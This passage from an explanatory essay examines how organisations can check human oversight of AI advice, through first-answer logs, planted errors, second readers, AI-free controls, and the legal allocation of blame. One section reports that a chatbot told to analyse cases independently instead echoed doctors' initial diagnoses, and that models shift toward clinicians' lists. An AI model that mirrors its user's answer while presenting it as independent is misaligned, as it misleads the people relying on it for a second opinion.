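Because the researchers had both sets of answers, they could also see that scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12. A hospital with such a record could pick out cases like those 12 for review. With only the final answers, it could not distinguish them from mistakes the doctors would have made alone.

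Answering first did not add much time in either study. Fogliato's two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. Everett's doctors took 688 seconds per case if they answered first and 631 if they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who did not fully follow the instructions to answer first raised that group's average to 723 seconds, which was significantly longer than the other group's. The smaller difference in the full sample may partly reflect skipped steps.

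Results vary more widely outside these two studies. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research on "cognitive forcing", which includes making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In one-off decisions, forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, but three forms of it did not reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measure reliance this way and found that 20 used novices rather than professionals.

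The first answer is independent only if the person sees nothing from the AI before giving it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag. The tagged scans may have been easier, but a radiologist who sees "normal" in the list of scans has already seen the AI's assessment. The same software has a "safety net" that prompts radiologists to reconsider when they pass a scan the AI rates as highly suspicious. They spent a median of 99 seconds on the scans that triggered it, so advice given after a decision can evidently still make people look again.

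### When the AI copies the doctor

The AI's answer must also be independent of the human's. The doctors in Everett's study pasted their first answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but did not do so reliably. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When it had not seen any doctor's answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor working on the same case only 3% of the time.

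Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, repeated this test with 61 published cases and 21 versions of AI models. When given an expert's list of possible diagnoses, the models produced lists that shared at least three items with it 93.5% of the time, up from 65.8%. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

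A doctor may write that "the AI independently reached the same diagnosis" when the AI had seen the doctor's diagnosis and repeated it. The doctor's first and final answers would then match, so the log would show no sign of influence. Software can prevent this by recording both the doctor's and the AI's answers before showing either one to the other.

### Errors planted on purpose

A recorded first answer shows what someone thought before seeing the AI's answer, but not how well they check an AI-written draft. Airports have long tested similar vigilance in baggage screeners by using software to insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software reveals that the threat was fictional; otherwise, it reports the miss. The results show how many planted threats each screener catches.

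A hospital could do the same with AI drafts, by adding a nonexistent fracture or deleting the mention of a real tumour. The catch rate would also help it estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors and find 60 genuine ones in the same period. If they catch genuine errors at the same 80% rate, the drafts contained about 75 genuine errors (60 / 0.8), and about 15 reached patients' files. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so the number missed could range from about 7 to 30.

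The estimate depends even more on how realistic the planted errors are. If genuine errors are subtler than the planted ones and radiologists catch only half of them, there were 120 genuine errors and the radiologists missed 60. The AI's own past mistakes are probably the best source of planted errors. The dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its coding agent's requests were deliberately obvious, and most testers still approved them. A low catch rate on obvious errors is strong evidence that reviewers miss genuine ones too, but a high rate would be little evidence that they catch subtler ones.

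Planting many errors also changes the behaviour being measured. In a 2005 laboratory study of simulated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A test in which one draft in ten is wrong could therefore overstate how well errors are caught by reviewers who normally see one bad draft in a thousand. Regular planting may still be worthwhile, because reviewers who often find errors keep looking for them.

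In live work, the software must also withdraw each planted error before it can harm anyone. At an airport, it can immediately display a notice that the error was planted. A hospital would have to hold back the signed report until the software had restored the correct text, and a delay of even a few minutes could matter in an emergency department. Testing on a separate set of old cases is safer, but people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

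### A second reader

Organisations can also estimate how many errors reviewers miss, without planting any, by having two people check the same work separately. Breast screening programmes in many European countries already have two radiologists read each mammogram.

Suppose Anna finds 40 errors in a batch of AI drafts, Ben finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Anna found 24 of Ben's 30, so her catch rate is about 80%, and the batch contains about 40 / 0.8 = 50 errors. Together they found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so they missed about four.

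This works only if an error that Anna misses is no harder for Ben to find than one she catches. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 errors worded so plausibly that neither Anna nor Ben would notice them. Their lists would not change, so they would still estimate that four errors remained, when the real number was 24. Fluent AI drafts may be especially likely to contain errors that both readers miss.

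Two readers can agree because they saw the same AI output rather than because they reached the same conclusion independently. In the veterinary study, radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with one another more than those who first gave their own answers (0.55 compared with 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Two signatures on an AI-assisted report are therefore weaker evidence than two signatures on reports written independently. The EU AI Act's requirement that two people "separately" verify a biometric match would be a stronger check if at least one of them had not seen the system's suggestion.

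### Cases without the AI

An organisation can measure the AI's overall influence by withholding its recommendations from randomly chosen cases. Suppose an insurer's doctors deny 20% of 900 claims decided with an AI recommendation and 12% of 100 claims decided without one. Because the claims were assigned at random, the best estimate is that the AI raises the denial rate by eight percentage points. With only 100 claims in the group without AI, the real effect could plausibly be anything from 1 to 15 points.

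This comparison requires neither recollection nor first answers, and it captures influence the doctors never noticed. It can contradict a collective claim such as "our doctors decide independently of the software". Like any group comparison, it can't show which of the 180 denials in the first group the AI caused.

Staff may also resist, as METR's programmers did when they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. In medicine, withholding AI also raises an ethical objection, because patients in the AI-free group could be harmed if the AI catches cancers that radiologists miss. A hospital could reduce that harm by showing the AI's opinion after the radiologist has decided but before anyone acts on the decision. This is equivalent to recording the radiologist's first answer on a random sample of cases.

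### Declaring AI use at the time

Memory for sources fades, so it seems sensible to have people declare AI use as it happens instead of in a statement at the end. Zindulka and colleagues present their results as a baseline for unaided memory, against which designers can judge tools that track AI use. They also point out that journals may ask about AI use in manuscripts drafted before the disclosure rule existed, when authors had no reason to keep notes.

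*Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes an editor in which authors declare their use of AI as they work. They write their requests to the AI as notes in the document, and the software keeps each request with the changes it produced. A reader could then see, for example, that the author had asked for a stronger conclusion and which sentences changed as a result. CoTrace, by contrast, has to reconstruct such links from a chat afterwards.

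There is little direct evidence that people report AI use more accurately when they declare it as it happens than when they declare it later. A good test would have half of a group declare each use as it happened and the other half declare everything at the end, then compare both with a log. HaLLMark comes closest, because its writers could mark AI-influenced text while they worked. They marked 3% of their text on average, but the study had no independent measure of AI influence, so it can't show whether that figure was accurate.

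Even people who declare their AI use immediately leave out influence they didn't notice, as with biased autocomplete, and AI they didn't know they were using. In *Exploring EFL Secondary Students' AI-generated Text Editing While Composition Writing* (2025), Apple's and Google's software automatically changed students' misspelled and half-typed words. A student who declared every deliberate use of a chatbot would have left those changes out.

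### Who pays for the record

All of these methods except declarations involve watching or testing people, and some people object. In the Humanly study, 30 writers rated statements on topics including accountability and anxiety over being recorded. They gave the system an average of 3.73 out of 5, and some were uneasy about such detailed recording. Another 30 people, who only had to inspect certificates, gave it 4.36 on questions about fairness and trust. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap only suggests that people view a record more favourably when it is of someone else, though that would not be surprising. Zhu and colleagues warn against turning the system into routine surveillance and call for local rules on consent, access, retention and appeals.

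Detailed logs can expose confidential information. A keystroke log of a legal brief can preserve a sentence about a weakness in the client's case even after the lawyer deletes it. A log of a doctor's prompts may contain a second copy of the patient's notes, in a system with different access rules. Most questions about oversight don't require this much detail. To find out whether a radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, a hospital needs only the radiologist's answer, the AI's answer, and the time of each.

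A record can also count against careful people. Suppose two radiologists each miss a tumour. One studied the image for four minutes and overruled a correct AI warning, while the other glanced at a different image and accepted an AI's false "normal". In the log, the first looks reckless and the second has an excuse. If staff expect to be judged this way, agreeing with the AI becomes the safer choice for them.

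Some designs make it easier to accept the AI's recommendation than to override it. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for mental health diagnosis, a clinician can accept a recommendation with one click but has to complete a short attestation to override it, a step meant to discourage impulsive changes. The attestations would then cover only the cases in which the clinician had clearly thought independently, and not those most likely to involve rubber-stamping. Polish job centres also put the burden of explanation on overrides. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions would spread that burden more fairly.

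Deleting logs early would ease some privacy concerns, but it would also remove evidence that could clear someone. If a radiologist were accused of having signed an AI's conclusion unread two years earlier, a record of their first answer could help their defense. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't guarantee that the record would still exist.

People can also record a first answer without really making a judgement. A busy radiologist who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer might click "normal" every time. The record would then falsely suggest independent judgement whenever the AI agreed. This would be easy to detect, because the radiologist's first answers would miss nearly every abnormality. It would be harder to detect a radiologist who reads each image a little less carefully because the AI will read it afterwards. Comparing first answers with answers to cases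 that the radiologist knows the AI will never see could reveal the difference, but it would mean withholding the AI from those cases.

People tend to dislike procedures that make them think more. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the measures that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The extra staff time is easier to predict. Planting one error per hundred drafts adds about 1% to the reading, while adding a second reader doubles it.

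For some work, it may be better to drop the human check than to keep a token one. The mammography researchers calculated that if no radiologist had read the 56.7% of scans that the AI tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group screened without AI. This calculation covers only one screening programme, but a clinic that dropped those readings could truthfully tell the patients that no radiologist had looked at their scans. If a radiologist instead signed off after a few seconds' glance, the record would suggest a review that barely took place.

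## What follows for legal responsibility and oversight

A radiologist's signature can identify who is responsible for a report even if it is poor evidence that the radiologist studied the scan. Some lawyers think assigning responsibility is the main purpose of a signature. Critics reply that this lets institutions blame people who had little chance of preventing errors.

### The case for signatures

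The defence of signatures is that they assign responsibility and encourage care, whatever the signer later remembers. The U.S. Supreme Court made this argument in *Pavelic*. A lawyer had failed to investigate enough before signing papers that accused his client's opponents of forgery, and a judge split a $100,000 penalty between him and his firm. The Court held that the rule on signing court papers, as then worded, allowed a penalty only against the signer. It reasoned that lawyers have more reason to check if they know they will bear the whole penalty. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), the Court extended the signer's personal duty to clients who sign court papers.

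A senior lawyer who signs a junior's brief without knowing which paragraphs came from a chatbot can still look up every case the brief cites. The threat of a penalty influences her before she signs, so its effect doesn't depend on whether she remembers the brief a month later.

The threat gives her a financial reason to check only if the average penalty for signing unread exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose checking the citations takes $600 worth of her time, 5% of such briefs contain a fake case, the court notices 80% of the fakes, and being caught costs her $20,000. Signing unread then costs her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800, so she saves money by checking. If better AI cuts the share of bad briefs to 1%, the average cost falls to $160 and she saves money by not checking. The penalty would then have to exceed $75,000 for checking to save her money.

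Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Pavelic*, pointed out that a signature also gives the court one person to question about a filing, perhaps years later. Unlike the threat of a penalty, this use depends on the signer's memory.

### When the signer has no time

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) suggest in *Humans in the Loop* that a person might legitimately be held responsible for an AI-assisted decision if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, meets these conditions fairly easily, since he could have looked up the cases.

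*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who doesn't pass because they must handle 300 proposals a day from an AI system. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviewer can do only 48 a day, and penalising them won't give them time for the other 252. The book concludes that an organisation relying on such a reviewer has designed its system for blame instead of control.

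Defenders of signatures can argue that reviewers are free to refuse, and that personal penalties give them a reason to stop approving what they can't check, which forces their employer to hire more people or slow the system down. This may well work with radiologists, who are scarce and have a licence to protect, but it is less likely to work with claims clerks, who are easier to replace.

Penalties also do little to prevent failures that signers can't detect. Paying people for right answers about film scenes barely reduced the harm from a misleading AI, and a financial incentive did not stop people from claiming ideas they had only improved. Requiring signatures is therefore a better way to get lawyers to look up citations than to get them to notice that a chatbot has changed their argument.

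### Blame without control

The opposing argument is best known by the term "moral crumple zone", from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

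One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off backup pumps that were cooling the reactor, and news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored trouble with a clogged filter for weeks.

Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking down, and the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

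Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't answer to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. She also limits her argument to public blame, so her cases don't show that courts make the same mistake. Crootof and colleagues extend the point to courts, citing research that US judges regularly put liability for accidents involving robots on a human in the loop.

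Operators aren't always blamed for a machine's errors. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the accidents became public, and the manufacturer took the blame instead of the technicians.

Attestations could make misplaced blame more common. A doctor who signs "I reviewed this" on every report creates a written claim that may later turn out to conflict with the log. Even if the doctor signed in good faith, the mistake will look like a lie, while the hospital that set the workload will have no signed statement to answer for.

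### Forty-one oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found that people can't reliably do the oversight they call for. Green argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems seem safe while moving the blame from agency leaders to frontline staff.

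In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. The evidence for that claim was the trial court's own account. The judge may have been right, but experiments on unnoticed influence suggest that a sincere judge could easily be wrong.

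Green also finds the ruling contradictory, because a tool that may not change any decision has no use. This seems too strong, since COMPAS could be worth having if it improved one sentence in ten, and Loomis's could have been among the other nine. Finding out which sentences it changed is harder, because judges' own accounts are unreliable.

Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors chose to depend on detectives to check each match, knowing that about 24 of every 25 would be wrong. The detective's failure is arguably more serious for the same reason, since a tool this unreliable might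 still produce useful leads if detectives checked each one.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too general. Intensive care doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses in a simulated ward, while few of Claude Code's testers rejected a dangerous command. Human review seems to work in some settings and hardly at all in others, so a law that only requires review could produce effective oversight or almost none. Better reviewers would not answer Green's other argument, that if a system violates people's rights even when it is accurate, catching its errors only makes it look more legitimate.

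### What is the human there to do?

Crootof and colleagues trace many bad oversight rules to what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after the old engineering phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". Lawmakers see that algorithms lack judgement or compassion, add a human who has them, and expect to get the best of both. They overlook that the combination has its own problems, such as a bored human who stops checking.

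Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the human is for, and they describe nine possible roles. Some of these don't depend on an accurate self-report. A person whose role is to slow a system down or to preserve a job can fulfil it without remembering anything about the decision. But a person who is supposed to correct errors has to actually review the output, and one who is supposed to justify decisions has to know the real reasons, or the explanation is only a rationalisation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks, whether or not it helps.

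Legal scholar Melanie Fink makes a similar point about public officials in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026). She says people are not very good at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can listen to someone affected by a decision. An official's claim to have heard an applicant's objection is also easier to test than a claim to have checked a score, because the applicant was there.

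This is a reason to keep people involved even where they catch few errors. *Better together*, a 2025 article on fairness and the AI Act, adds that oversight makes natural persons accountable when an AI system can't be legally liable. That is a fair argument for having a human answer for a decision, but a weaker one for choosing the person who clicked "approve" over the person who bought the system.

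### Proving that oversight under Article 14 works

The EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that placing this duty on providers is awkward because the provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls many other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. They think the Act can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, though it doesn't say so explicitly.

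Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning, but a warning made no difference in the biased autocomplete experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a measure that fails to make overseers aware of the bias should not satisfy it. Courts have not yet ruled on this argument.

Even under that stricter reading, it would be hard to prove that a particular overseer was biased. One decision is rarely enough evidence, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare it with. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job and the software selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% fairness threshold. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably accept the list.

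Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from experts who examine the working conditions and records, including the time stamps on decisions. Such evidence would not rely on what overseers say about their own minds, but it would still need records with the right content. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the duty to record events and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. For instance, a log might show that an overseer clicked "approve" at 10:14 but not what was on the screen.

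A provider afraid of automation bias might also design its system in a way that makes overseers reject its outputs too often. The Act names no other bias, so it gives providers less reason to worry about excessive rejection. This would harm people such as a patient whose doctor dismisses a correct warning.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but doesn't oblige deployers to carry them out. That reading is debatable, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, which must cover oversight. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Fink warns that human overseers may become a "liability sponge" for failures they can't realistically prevent, and that other safeguards may weaken as human oversight increases.

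### Moving the burden to institutions

Green proposes that government agencies prove that oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would write a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision and giving experimental evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers could begin with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then test the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report, and the agency would monitor how staff used the algorithm after adopting it.

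When nobody knows whether review works, the agency can go ahead under most current rules but would have to wait under Green's proposal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly discusses empirical evaluations of oversight as a way to test compliance with the AI Act.

The main objections are cost and delay. A small town may be unable to pay for experiments, and its residents lose out if a good system arrives two years late. Test results can also go out of date when the vendor updates the software. An agency's report is also a kind of self-report, from an organisation that wants approval, so someone independent should run the tests or at least see the raw results. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives the EU some time to work out these problems, though Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*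 that the EU gained only time.

Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to the companies that develop AI, arguing that contracts and existing legal doctrines distance these companies from the injuries their products cause. The EU is already moving in this direction. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt its new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers injuries and damage to property or data, but a rejected loan applicant couldn't use it to claim for lost income.

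Vendors can reasonably reply that they don't decide how many cases a hospital gives each doctor. If they have to pay for harm caused by overwork, they may raise prices for careful hospitals too. Making the deployer (here, the hospital) liable avoids that problem, because the deployer controls the workload and can bargain with the vendor. Employers are often already liable for their staff's negligence, and data protection law holds the organisation accountable no matter who approved the decision. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviewed its actions.

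The justices in *Pavelic* disagreed about whether sharing liability with the firm makes the signer less careful. The majority thought that a signer would take more care if the firm could not share the penalty. Marshall thought that lawyers might take more care if their mistakes could also cost their firm money. Neither side cited measurements. The firm's share of liability matters more in AI-assisted work than it did in 1989, because the firm usually chooses the tool and decides how quickly the work must be done.

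### Which arrangements need a true account?

Under strict liability, a party must pay for harm even if no one proves it was careless. An outcome audit checks results directly, for example by having outside doctors re-examine a sample of denied claims. Neither has to start with the reviewer's own account, unlike several common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it needs from the person | If their account is honestly wrong |
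|---|---|---|
| Declaration of the human share of a work | An accurate account of who contributed what | It fails |
| Exemption for work that a human reviewed | A true claim of review | It fails if regulators accept the claim without other evidence |
| Investigation based on the reviewer's explanation | Accurate memory and insight into influence | It fails |
| Penalty for signing without reasonable checks | Evidence of what they checked | It is weaker, unless the error itself shows a lack of checking |
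| Employer's liability for staff negligence | Evidence of whether they were careless | It is weaker |
| Strict liability of the deployer | Nothing about the quality of review | It still works |
| Outcome audit | Nothing | It still works |

Exemptions based on human involvement deserve particular suspicion because they reward companies for claiming it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Like the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions, that exclusion would have given companies an incentive to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without saying what the human did. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that, as worded, the GDPR's test seems to be whether a human was present in the decision, while the AI Act's is whether oversight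 was effective. The regulators' test of meaningful involvement narrows that gap only if the evidence comes from a source other than the company's description.

An arrangement can also move from one row to another. An exemption for reviewed work becomes much safer if the organisation must show that its reviewers catch planted errors. Strict liability can become less safe if the defendant is allowed to argue that the AI made no difference to the outcome, because the court may then ask the reviewer what they would have decided alone.

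### One missed tumour

Suppose an AI-drafted report omits a small lung tumour, and a radiologist signs it under the words "I reviewed the images". She had dozens of similar scans to read that day. She remembers studying this one, but she read only the draft. The delay in treatment costs the patient $200,000.

The hospital investigates by asking the radiologist what happened. She says sincerely that she studied the scan and saw no tumour. An expert then testifies, also sincerely, that careful radiologists sometimes miss tumours this small, so the patient can't prove negligence and bears the whole loss.

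If a log shows that the radiologist never opened the scan, the hospital or its insurer will probably have to pay. The patient is better off, but the radiologist appears to have lied and may lose her job. The hospital manager who gave her too many scans and the vendor may face no questions unless someone also investigates why the draft was wrong.

Under strict liability, the hospital pays in both versions, and the patient's compensation doesn't depend on the radiologist's memory or the log. The hospital also has more reason to prevent such cases. Suppose it has 20 a year, costing $4 million in total, and only five of the patients can prove negligence. If patients have to prove negligence, the hospital pays $1 million and the patients bear the other $3 million. Hiring more radiologists would cost $1.5 million and prevent half of the cases. That would save the hospital $500,000 under the negligence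 rule and $2 million under strict liability, so the hospital would gain financially from the hiring only under strict liability.

If strict liability applied only to AI-assisted reports, the hospital could avoid it by going back to reports written without AI, even if radiologists working alone miss more tumours. Applying it to every report would remove that incentive, but the hospital would then have to pay damages even for tumours that no radiologist could have seen.
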